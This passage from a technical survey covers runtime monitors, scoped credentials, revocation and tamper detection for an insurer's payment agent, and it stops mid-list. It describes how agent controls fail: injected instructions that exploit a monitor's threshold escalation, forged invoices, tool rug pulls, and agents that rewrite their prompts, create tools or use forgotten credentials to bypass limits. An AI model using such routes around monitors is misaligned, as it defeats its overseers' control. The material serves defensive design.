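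A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change what the program does as well as halt it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. Suppose every payment must have an entry in the insurer's ledger, and the agent normally pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either do so before the payment, which blocks legitimate work, or let the payment through, after which the agent may never write the entry. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the payment until the agent tries to write the entry, then let both go through.

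Holding an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. If the ledger entry has to include the bank's confirmation number, the agent cannot write it until the payment has gone through. The monitor would then have to release the payment and insert the entry itself.

### C-Trace and four data protection rules

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies this kind of monitoring to the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, of which the UK has kept its own version. The paper's monitor, C-Trace, intercepts everything that passes between the agent and its tools and turns it into a trace of typed events. The six types are user messages, agent replies, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests.

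C-Trace annotates each event e with C(e), the categories of personal data it involves, and U(e), the purposes it serves. A policy file supplies D, the purposes the firm has declared; L, the purposes that need no consent because the firm relies on a legitimate interest; and N(u), the data needed for purpose u. The table gives the four rules in this notation, with a dot standing for any value. The rules apply to every event eᵢ.

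| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | For every c ∈ C(eᵢ) and u ∈ U(eᵢ): processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ u ∉ L ⇒ ∃ j < i: eⱼ = Consent(·, u, yes) | Use data for a purpose only after someone has consented to that purpose |
| Purpose limitation | U(eᵢ) ⊆ D | Use data only for declared purposes |
| Data minimisation | eᵢ is a tool call ⇒ C(eᵢ) ⊆ ⋃ N(u), over all u ∈ U(eᵢ) | Give a tool only the data its purposes need |
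| Erasure | eᵢ = Erasure(·, s) ∧ j > i ⇒ eⱼ does not disclose s | After a person s has asked for erasure, disclose nothing that identifies them |

In one example, a customer tells a shop's agent that they agreed to marketing the day before and asks it to sign them up. C-Trace records consent only when the application's own opt-in mechanism reports it, so it does not count the customer's statement as consent and blocks the marketing email. Nor would it count the words "consent obtained" on a hospital invoice.

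C-Trace forwards an event that complies with all four rules. If an event breaks one, C-Trace can redact it, for example by removing a date of birth that the tool doesn't need, and then check it again. Otherwise it blocks the event. It checks later events against a trace that omits blocked events, and keeps a separate audit trace that includes the refusals.

Only the consent and erasure formulas refer to earlier events. The other two compare a single event with the policy file, so a check without memory could enforce them if it had the same file and annotations.

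The consent formula also needs changes before an insurer could use it. It accepts any earlier consent to the purpose, whoever gave it, even if that consent was later withdrawn. That may be adequate for a short conversation with one customer. The claims agent handles many patients, so its rule should require that the same patient's most recent decision about the same purpose was to consent. The erasure rule needs exceptions too, since the law lets firms keep and use some data despite an erasure request. Kahani and colleagues suggest adding these exceptions separately for each purpose.

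### How C-Trace performed

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace with four agents: a shop assistant, an airline's customer service agent, a medical records agent and an agent that checks the identity of new bank customers. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers set them up to carry out every request, so that the model's own refusals would not make the monitor look better. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues and 100 legitimate ones. Half of the attacks were generated variations on a few requests, and the other half opened with prompts from published collections of attacks.

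For comparison, the researchers ran the agents with no monitor, with a filter that blocked any tool call containing sensitive categories such as health data, and with Presidio, Microsoft's software for recognising personal data. A fourth baseline blocked events at random, which stopped at least one event in 72% to 88% of legitimate dialogues. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the shop assistant when the researchers used the published prompts.

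| Rule attacked | No monitor | Category filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Purpose limitation | 78 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Data minimisation | 100 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Erasure | 96 | 90 | 96 | 0 |

C-Trace stopped every attack on all four agents and blocked nothing in the legitimate dialogues. The category filter did as well against excessive data collection, but it blocked 98% of the bank's legitimate dialogues because identity checks require details such as a date of birth. The consent and erasure results are good evidence for giving a monitor memory, but the purpose limitation results are weaker evidence because neither filter had the list of declared purposes.

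These scores assume that C-Trace recognises every category of data correctly. A separate program checked whether each attack had succeeded, but it used the same trace and policy and applied much the same tests, such as whether a marketing call went out without recorded consent. If the trace describes every event correctly, a correct monitor must block everything this program would count as a success. The 0% therefore confirms that the logic works, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would describe events correctly in a real firm.

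To check whether the rules capture the law, the researchers gave the text of the GDPR to GPT-4o-mini, which also ran the agents, and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. Its judgments matched the program's in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of those about consent.

The researchers then introduced recognition errors. In one set of tests, C-Trace randomly missed some of the data categories present in an event, and in another it added categories that were not there. The table shows the worst result for any agent and rule. The attack success figures count only dialogues in which the unmonitored agent had committed a violation.

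| Error rate | Attack success when C-Trace missed categories | False positives when C-Trace added categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

Missed categories are dangerous because the consent rule in effect fails open. If C-Trace misses all the personal data in an email, C(e) is empty, so the rule has nothing to check and the email goes out. The success rate of attacks on purpose limitation stayed at 0% throughout, because that rule does not use the data categories.

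The figure could be higher than 12% for software that misses 10% of categories, because the test spread the errors at random. An attacker who finds one way of writing a date of birth that the software misses can use it every time. Kahani and colleagues recommend using software that misses as little as possible and refusing events whose category is unclear.

Checking the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, and at most 3.6 microseconds for 95% of events. In practice, the delay would depend mainly on the software that recognises the data. The researchers used simple text patterns in place of a production classifier.

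### VIGIL: the right steps in the right order

C-Trace has four fixed rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for rules that come with an agent's "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what the agent can do. A language model translates the written instructions into a small formal language. An SMT solver then checks the trace, including the proposed call, against each rule.

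The language can express that something must never happen, that one step must come before another, or that one step must follow another, possibly within a set number of events. It can also prohibit an action from one event until another, such as payments to a hospital from a fraud report until staff clear it. The insurer could write the rule for a hospital's new bank account as follows:

pay(account = x) requires an earlier confirm(account = x)

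The shared x means that staff must have confirmed the same account that the agent is about to pay. Without it, confirming any hospital's account would allow a payment to the fraudster. When Li and colleagues removed the link between rules and the arguments of commands, the share of violations that VIGIL caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

VIGIL can block a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step, but it waits until the run ends to check obligations that are still open. If a payment must be followed by a ledger entry, VIGIL would report a missing entry only after the money had gone. A monitor that held the payment could prevent this.

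Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, Progent and a language model that judged the whole trace. They used 152 labelled runs, of which 72 broke a rule.

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

This test favoured VIGIL, since many of the violations depended on the order of steps and on matching values, which AgentSpec and Progent are not designed to track. The advantage almost disappeared on AgentDojo, where one call usually reveals the violation. There VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the language model caught 297 with 34.

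A monitor like VIGIL can make errors when the trace leaves out steps or a rule is translated incorrectly. One agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL missed the violation because the trace recorded the whole script as a single event. In another case, the instructions restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translated rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a single change.

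VIGIL treats the trace as complete, so any step missing from it counts as not having happened. If a clerk confirmed the hospital's new account by telephone but forgot to record the call, VIGIL would block a legitimate payment.

The solver took an average of 0.27 seconds per run, while the translation took 4.05 seconds. The insurer could translate its rules once, have someone correct the translation, and reuse it.

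Li and colleagues also tested skills published by companies and open-source projects, replacing outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the commands. VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. One skill from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date. The agent's version check did not confirm that the program was recent enough, but the agent kept issuing commands. A monitor that checked each command separately would have found nothing wrong.

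### RATION: limits on how much an agent does

Some violations depend on how many times an agent takes an action. An agent may restart a service once to fix a fault, but if a hidden instruction makes it restart the service repeatedly, the service can stay offline. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that counts an agent's actions during a task and applies both hard limits and softer thresholds.

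The hard limits, such as "send at most two emails" or a maximum amount for each transfer, come from the user's request. RATION blocks any call that would break a limit, and any call to a tool that similar tasks have not used. The thresholds apply to total tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens. By default, RATION sets each threshold so that 95% of earlier runs of similar tasks stayed within it.

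When a call would take the agent over a threshold, RATION holds it and tells the agent to reread the user's request. It also raises the threshold by half, so that it does not keep interrupting a task that is legitimately long. The agent may then propose the same call again. After n interventions, a threshold that started at T has become:

T × 1.5ⁿ

Each intervention multiplies the threshold by 1.5, so six multiply it by about 11.4. If the threshold for calls that change data or contact outsiders started at 8, the agent could make 91 such calls after six interventions. Twelve interventions would raise the threshold about 130-fold.

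The threshold therefore slows the agent down without setting a maximum. The model also decides whether to continue, and an injected instruction may already have misled it. This is tolerable for web searches, but not for payments or disclosures. The insurer could set a fixed ceiling, or allow one or two increases and then pass the task to a person. Du and colleagues likewise expect interactive systems to ask the user what to do.

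The researchers tried to exploit this weakness on a set of telecoms tasks, using an injected instruction that told the agent to repeat any call a checkpoint questioned. The attack succeeded in 0.6% of cases, although RATION's hard limits were also active. Attacks refined over up to 200 runs succeeded in 15.7% of cases, but they did so by altering tool descriptions, which RATION trusts. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and refined the attacks again, the success rate was 1.2%.

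Most of the protection came from the hard rules. On AgentDyn, limits taken from the user's request lowered the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Also restricting the agent to the usual tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. But the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, and they did not reduce attack success on the telecoms tasks.

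On DTap, a harder test with tasks from 14 fields, RATION lowered the average attack success rate with GPT-5.4 from 38.7% to 16.5%, but results varied widely by field. In finance the rate fell from 32.8% to 10.3%. In medicine it fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%, which is too high for a hospital to rely on RATION alone.

Counting can also help when there is no attacker. In 12 tasks, Du and colleagues made a requested web page unavailable. The agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of the runs without a defence and in none of the runs with RATION. The unsafe action was usually searching parts of the site that the user had not asked for.

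RATION keeps a separate count for each task, so if six forged invoices arrive as six tasks, the count starts from zero each time. Enforcing the insurer's daily payment limit requires a total across all tasks and agents.

### A limit that several agents share

Suppose the insurer has already paid £9,000 of its £10,000 daily limit. The claims agent gives two invoices for £900 each to two sub-agents, which process them at the same time.

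| Step | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total, £9,000 | | £9,000 |
| 2 | | Reads the total, £9,000 | £9,000 |
| 3 | Finds that £9,900 is within the limit and pays | | £9,900 |
| 4 | | Finds that £9,900 is within the limit and pays | £10,800 |

Each sub-agent calculated correctly from the total it had read, but together they exceeded the limit by £800. This was possible because the delay between reading the total and paying gave another agent time to make a payment. Kyvvu's system has a related weakness. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that its shared record takes time to update, so the system may miss violations when many agents act at once.

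Zhou and Zhang describe the standard solution, which is to check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Let S be the amount already paid, R the amount reserved for payments in progress, and a the new payment. The system that keeps the total applies this rule and lets no other request run until it has finished:

If S + R + a ≤ £10,000, add a to R and approve the payment. Otherwise refuse it.

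For sub-agent A, the sum is £9,000 + £0 + £900 = £9,900, so the system reserves £900. For sub-agent B, it is £9,000 + £900 + £900 = £10,800, so the system refuses. If B asks first, B gets the reservation and the system refuses A. When a payment succeeds, the system moves its amount from R to S. If it definitely fails, the system subtracts the amount from R. S + R therefore never exceeds £10,000, and neither do the day's payments, provided that no payment goes out without a reservation.

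The insurer could instead give each sub-agent half of the remaining £1,000. This needs no coordination, but neither sub-agent could pay £900, even though one such payment would be within the limit.

A payment request that times out is harder to handle, because the bank may or may not have made the payment. The system should keep the money reserved until the bank confirms the outcome. Releasing it early could let the agents exceed the limit, and repeating the request could pay the hospital twice. Payment systems usually prevent double payment by attaching an identifier to the request so that they can recognise a repeat.

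Zhou and Zhang point out that this is less reliable with agents. After a timeout, a conventional program repeats the same request, but an agent may make a new plan and split the payment in two or use a different tool. The new requests would then carry different identifiers. The insurer can prevent this by having the enforcement point create the identifier from the claim and invoice numbers, and by capping the total paid under each identifier at the invoice amount.

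Reservations can also cause false blocks. If the system reserved money for every suspicious invoice waiting for a clerk, a few forgeries could use up the daily limit and delay honest hospitals' payments. The enforcement point should therefore reserve money only after the payment has passed every other check and received any approval it needs.

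## Credentials that carry the limits of the task

The insurer's limits work only where some component applies them. Suppose that during a trial a developer gave the claims agent the payment system's API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. The key never expires, and the payment system accepts any payment request that includes it. The agent framework checks payments against the insurer's policy, which allows only registered accounts and at most £2,000. If the agent writes a script that contacts the payment system directly, the payment system will pay without checking these limits, because it doesn't have the policy.

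A thief could also use an agent's API key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, points out that an API key does not prove who is using it, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. It adds that even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. Taking the key away from the agent is therefore not enough if a copy remains in a file the agent can read.

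The alternative is to put the limits in the credential itself, so that the payment system receives them with every request.

### An identity of the agent's own

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as an employee. If it logs in as a claims handler, for example, it can do everything the handler can do, and the payment log shows the handler's name whichever of them made the payment. NIST recommends that each agent instead have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

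A firm can do this internally with SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about a program and the machine it runs on before issuing an identity. The payment system can then distinguish the agent from the handler, and the insurer can withdraw the agent's access without locking the handler out. But an agent keeps the same identity after a forged invoice misleads it.

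Customers' own agents are harder to identify, as the American banks found. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

### A token for one payment

The payment system also needs to know on whose behalf the agent is acting. OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, lets a program use a service for someone without having that person's password. The program presents an access token, which it gets from an authorization server. An extension from 2020, RFC 8693, defines token exchange, which could work as follows:

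1. The claims handler logs in and opens the claim, and the agent receives a token that identifies the handler.
2. The agent sends this token and its own credential to the insurer's authorization server and asks for permission to pay.
3. The server checks both, confirms that the handler may delegate the payment, and returns a new token that names the handler and the agent.

RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the handler. The insurer should avoid this because it recreates the problem of the shared login.

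Traditional OAuth tokens express permissions as scopes, short labels such as "payments:write", which would cover any payment to anyone. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds details. For the £1,450 invoice, the contents of the token could be:

```
{
  "iss": "insurer-authorization-server",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "claims-handler-27",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" },
  "iat": 1796637600,
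  "exp": 1796637900,
  "jti": "token-9052",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "claim_payment",
    "claim": "C-4821",
    "payee": "provider-318",
    "max_pence": 145000
  }]
}
```

The "sub" field names the person whose authority the agent is using, "act" names the agent, and "aud" names the only service that should accept the token. The two long numbers are times in seconds, and the token expires 300 seconds after the server issues it. The server signs the token, so changing any field makes the signature invalid. The payment system looks up the account number in the registry under provider-318, which is St Anne's entry, and the token does not include the account number from the invoice.

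This protection depends on the server taking the payee and the maximum from the insurer's own claim file and price list. If it accepted whatever the agent asked for, a misled agent could obtain a correctly signed token to pay a fraudster. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose a token's permissions by how closely those permissions match the meaning of the task, and caution that this choice may depend on a model.

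To enforce the maximum, the payment system also has to keep a running total of what it has paid on the claim, as it does for the daily limit. If it compared each payment with the token separately, the agent could pay St Anne's £1,450 several times in five minutes.

Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a secret key that the agent keeps and uses to sign each request. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the key. DPoP does not protect against a misled agent, because the agent has the key and will sign the request itself.

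### Passing the token to a sub-agent

Suppose the claims agent hands the payment to a helper. If it passes on an ordinary token unchanged, the helper gets all the authority in it, and the log attributes the payment to the claims agent. With token exchange, the helper would get its own token, with this entry:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-helper",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" }
}
```

The outer name is the current actor and the inner name is the agent that delegated the work. Under RFC 8693, services are to treat earlier actors as information only, so the chain helps an investigator but does not limit what the helper can do. The standard also does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the insurer has to configure its authorization server to refuse a higher amount, a different payee or a later expiry.

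Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers described in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the server. Each restriction is called a caveat. The format relies on HMAC, a function that computes a code from a secret key and a text, and that nobody can feasibly run backwards to find the key. If K is the server's secret key, id is the token's identifier and c₁ to cₘ are the caveats, the codes are:

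s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last code, sₘ. To add a caveat, the holder uses sₘ as the key for the next code. To remove the last caveat, the holder would need sₘ₋₁, which the token does not contain. The payment system knows K, so it can recalculate the whole chain. It accepts a request only if the final code matches and the request meets every caveat. If A(c) is the set of requests that meet caveat c, the token allows:

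A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₘ)

A further caveat can shrink this set or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it.

Suppose the server issues the token for the invoice as a macaroon at 10:00. At 10:01 the claims agent adds two caveats, "only payment-helper" and "before 10:02", and passes the token on.

| The helper's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay St Anne's £1,450 for claim C-4821 at 10:01 | Allow | The request meets every caveat |
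| Pay the account on the invoice | Refuse | The token allows only the registered account |
| Add the caveat "at most £5,000", then pay St Anne's £5,000 | Refuse | The £1,450 caveat still applies |
| Pay St Anne's at 10:03 | Refuse | The helper's version has expired, although the agent's lasts until 10:05 |
| Use the token to email the patient's record | Refuse | The mail system does not accept tokens for the payment system |

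Nothing forces the claims agent to add the caveats, and a misled agent might pass the token on without them. The server's original limits must therefore be tight enough that any helper can safely hold the token. The same applies to CAPMAS, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey that combines macaroons with permissions chosen by meaning. The cryptography stops later agents from widening those permissions, but it cannot narrow them if they were too broad at the start.

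Any service that can verify a macaroon with K can also use K to create one without caveats. The insurer could use a different key for each service, or a format with public-key signatures, which a service can verify but not create.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Some services accept only a broad key. The insurer can then give the key to a custodian, a separate program that makes requests for the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe two such systems. MiniScope handles the agent's requests during a session without exposing reusable credentials to it. SUDP ties a user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. Applied to the insurer, a design like SUDP would work in four steps:

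1. The agent proposes a payment of £1,450 to provider-318 for claim C-4821.
2. The claims handler approves that exact description.
3. The custodian checks that the proposal matches the approval and that nobody has used the approval before.
4. The custodian builds the request, adds the key, sends it and returns the result to the agent.

An injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal a key it has never had. However, the custodian can become a confused deputy if it adds the key to any web request the agent writes. The key stays secret, but the agent can still do everything the key allows. The custodian should therefore build the request itself from the approved fields. It also needs strong protection, since a break-in could expose every key it holds.

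### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

MCP's authorization specification builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of OAuth. It covers how an agent's host finds the right authorization server, obtains a token and presents it to a tool server. Since June 2025 it has also forbidden tool servers to forward the tokens they receive and required them to reject tokens meant for other services, so a token for a document converter should not work at the payment tool.

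Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules apply to tools the agent reaches over HTTP. Tools running on the same machine usually take credentials from the local environment. Zhou and Zhang note that the specification standardizes only coarse scopes. A token with the scope "payments:write" could comply fully with the specification and still let the agent pay the account on the forged invoice. The insurer has to add the limits on claim, payee and amount, make sure they reach any sub-agents, and protect the credential the payment tool uses with the bank.

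MCP also has an elicitation feature that requests more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that it could be used to ask for passwords, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol advises against requesting passwords this way, but a malicious tool could still do so.

### NIST's proposals and their status

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would run at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The draft consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give it only the permissions it needs when nobody can predict what it will have to do. It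 lists OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE among the standards to consider, and proposes tracking the sources of prompts and data to inform decisions about an agent's actions.

The project would cover agents within a firm, such as the insurer's, and initially exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore not solve the problem that led American banks to restrict third-party agents.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In an August post that draws on these responses, NIST criticises shared logins, long-lived keys, broad permissions and heavy reliance on human approval. It argues that firms can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions for a single service. Other standards are still in development, including Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry limits through a chain of people and agents.

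Not all respondents favoured building on OAuth alone. SpruceID asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with credentials that carry specific permissions, and to measure the security, scalability and running costs of each. This would be a useful test, though SpruceID builds digital credential software, according to its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), and so has an interest in the result.

A reader who commented on the August post objected that a firm can know every identity and correctly authorize every step, yet lose track of whether the agent is still doing what someone originally authorized. This problem is serious for a token that allows any payment up to £2,000, but smaller for one that names the claim and the payee, because that leaves the agent little room to depart from the task.

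NIST published the second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October. The August post had announced it as a set of identity and authorization principles for durable agent design. The tenets are non-binding guidance for firms. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments", with a practice guide planned. In September, NIST (2026) released separate final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from attackers.

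### What revocation stops

Suppose the agent receives its token at 10:00 and a claims handler discovers at 10:02 that the invoice is forged. The handler can revoke the token, but how soon services refuse it depends on how they check it. If the payment system checks every token with the authorization server, revocation takes effect immediately, but payments stop whenever the server is offline. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, the token works until it expires at 10:05. A short lifetime limits this delay, whereas an unrevoked API key would keep working indefinitely.

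The insurer also has to revoke any permissions the agent passed on. All versions of a macaroon share one identifier, so refusing that identifier blocks them all. Token exchange creates separate tokens, so the server has to record which token each one came from. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that can remove a single link between agents. If the payment helper also serves a refunds agent, the insurer can withdraw the claims agent's delegation without stopping the refunds work. The insurer then has to ensure that the helper cannot use its refunds permission to pay the claim.

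Some work may already be queued when a permission is revoked. For example, the agent might have queued an email at 10:01, when it still had permission to send it. The mail system should check the permission again just before sending, or the email could go out after the revocation.

Revoking access cannot recall the email if it has already been sent. Copies of the data may also remain in the insurer's systems. For example, the agent may have stored a summary of the medical record, which it can still read after losing access to the record. The insurer has to find and delete such copies separately. Revoking one token also leaves the agent running with any other credentials it has.

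### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

Revoking an agent's token also does not determine the outcome of a payment already in progress. If the payment system's request to the bank times out, the payment system has to query the bank for the outcome with its own credential, because the agent's token may have expired by then.

A payment request with an identifier is safe to repeat because the bank stores the identifier with the result. If the bank receives the same identifier again, it returns the stored result instead of making a second payment. It should also refuse a request that reuses the identifier with a different amount or payee.

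The table shows how an agent can defeat this by making a new plan when the bank has made the first payment but its confirmation never arrived.

| | A program repeats the request | The agent makes a new plan |
|---|---|---|
| First request | £1,450, identifier P1 | £1,450, identifier P1 |
| After the timeout | £1,450, identifier P1 | Two payments of £725, identifiers P2 and P3 |
| What the bank does | Finds P1 and returns the first result | Finds no record of P2 or P3 and pays both |
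| Total paid | £1,450 | £2,900 |

The insurer can prevent this double payment by deriving the identifier from the claim and invoice numbers and capping the total paid under it. But this fails if the hospital resends the bill under a new invoice number, or if the agent switches to another payment tool that does not use the same identifier. The insurer should not base the identifier on the token's number, because the agent may need a new token after five minutes, and the bank would then treat the repeated request as a new payment.

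The authorization server can close these gaps if every payment tool requires one of its tokens. While the outcome of a payment is unknown, the server issues no other payment token for the same claim, and the payment tools reject any existing tokens for that claim, even if they are still valid. The agent's new plan then fails regardless of which tool it uses or how it splits the amount. If the bank never received the first request, the hospital has to wait until the insurer confirms this and allows the payment.

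## Detecting unauthorized change to the agent and proving what it did

A token can identify the claims agent, the claim and the payee, but it does not show whether the agent has changed since the insurer approved it. If somebody edits the agent's standing instructions so that it no longer checks whether a treatment took place, the agent keeps its identity and credentials. A hospital could then bill the agreed price for an operation it never performed, and the payment to its registered account would pass every check described so far.

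### The parts whose change alters behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends on several parts, and no single method detects changes to all of them.

| Part | A change that would matter | How the insurer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier substitutes a cheaper model | Compare the version name; repeat test questions |
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | Someone removes the treatment check | Compare a fingerprint of the text |
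| Tools and their descriptions | A PDF converter starts copying invoices to an outsider | Compare fingerprints; rerun recorded inputs; watch its network connections |
| Memory | The agent saves a forged account number as a fact | Track the source of each entry |
| Retrieved reference data | A clerk changes a hospital's account in the registry | Keep a signed log of who approved each edit |
| Policy | Someone raises the £2,000 limit | Compare a fingerprint of the rules |

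*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which changes to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X, reached users. Grok's operators blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Comparing fingerprints

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text that matches it. The insurer can use this to check the agent:

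1. When it approves the agent, it computes a separate fingerprint for the instructions, each tool definition, the policy and the settings that name the model.
2. It signs the list and stores it where the agent cannot change it.
3. At the start of each task, the host recomputes the fingerprints from the exact text it is about to load.
4. If any fingerprint differs, the host refuses to start the task and reports which part has changed.

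The insurer should convert each definition to a standard format first. Otherwise a harmless change in spacing would stop every claim.

A check at the start of a task also misses later changes. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to run code can rewrite its own prompt or create new tools, such as a function that sends email without using the controlled email tool. The insurer can make the approved files read-only and repeat the check before each payment.

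Fingerprints work best for parts that rarely change. The registry changes legitimately whenever a hospital switches banks, so the insurer needs to know who approved each edit and on what evidence.

Even a perfect match can miss some changes. The supplier may update a hosted model without renaming it, a tool's server may behave differently while the tool's definition stays the same, and an earlier document may have planted a false statement in the agent's memory.

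### Hardware attestation

An intruder could alter the host software that computes the fingerprints so that it reports the approved values. Hardware attestation moves the first measurement into the processor. As a program loads into a protected area of memory, the processor computes the program's hash and signs a report containing it with a key that ordinary software cannot read. The party requesting the report supplies a fresh random number for the processor to include, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The insurer's authorization server could require such a report before it issues a payment token.

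Host attestation would establish that the approved software had loaded, and this software could then check the agent's instructions and tools. Host attestation would not cover a model running on the supplier's computers unless the supplier also offered attestation. The supplier could instead provide a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an output, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

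Rhodes and Kang raise the more basic objection that attested code can still take an unauthorized sequence of actions. The claims agent runs the same code whether it pays the hospital's registered account or the forged one. The invoice is an input, so it does not affect the measurement.

### Signed tool definitions

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), notes that current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. A supplier can therefore get a harmless tool approved and then make it malicious, an attack security researchers call a rug pull.

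*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often entries in the public MCP registry change. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently, for example when their descriptions were rewritten under the same identifiers. About 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes may be ordinary maintenance. The registry does not store tool definitions, so a firm has to keep its own copy of what it approved.

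*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which the supplier signs each tool's definition. The definition includes the tool's description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The host verifies the signature and compares the definition with the approved one.

| What the host receives | Response in ETDI |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Reject it |
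| A tool it has not seen before | Ask the user to approve it |
| The approved version, unchanged | Accept it |
| The approved version number with different content | Log tampering and ask the user to approve it again |
| A newer version | Ask the user to approve it |
| An older version | Log a warning and follow the firm's policy |

Two of these responses are too lenient for a payment tool. Different content under an old version number is a strong sign of trouble, so the insurer should refuse the tool instead of asking a busy clerk to approve it. It should also refuse older versions, because an attacker could use a correctly signed old release to bring back a flaw the supplier has fixed.

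ETDI can also include a fingerprint of the tool's interface specification, but the code behind the interface can change without any change to the specification. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate a rug pull with a wallpaper tool that begins searching the user's documents for financial files. If the supplier did not change the signed definition, the tool would still pass the signature and fingerprint checks.

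Code signing has a similar limit. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that the signature on a release covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the code. The signature proves who published the release, but not what the code does with the data it receives.

### Testing what a tool does

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool's behaviour directly. When a firm approves a tool, the system records the tool's responses to a set of valid inputs. Later it sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps.

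In repeated tests over eleven weeks, seven of 59 tools from 16 published servers changed their responses although their version numbers stayed the same. In a separate test with an agent, the method reduced the number of tasks affected by corrupted tool data from 15 of 16 to 9. It always missed two altered tools because none of the recorded inputs triggered the difference.

The insurer could send old invoices to its PDF converter and compare the extracted text. This would expose a converter that altered every account number, but not one that returned the right text and secretly sent a copy to an outsider. To prevent such leaks, the insurer has to restrict which hosts the converter can contact. Payment tools are harder to test, because the insurer can't make real payments just to test them, and a test mode would let a malicious server recognise the test.

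### A hosted model that changes behind its name

The insurer cannot compute the hash of a model that runs on a supplier's computers. It receives only the model's name and outputs, and the name may stay the same when something important changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

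Repeated test questions can reveal such changes. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a test for resellers that may secretly substitute a cheaper model. It uses questions with a short list of possible answers, such as a request to pick a number or a colour. Models favour some answers over others, and their preferences differ. The test has four steps:

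1. The auditor asks a trusted copy of the model five such questions, 1,000 times each, and records how often each answer occurs.
2. The auditor asks the suspect service each question 50 times.
3. For each question, the auditor compares the two sets of answers with a chi-squared test:

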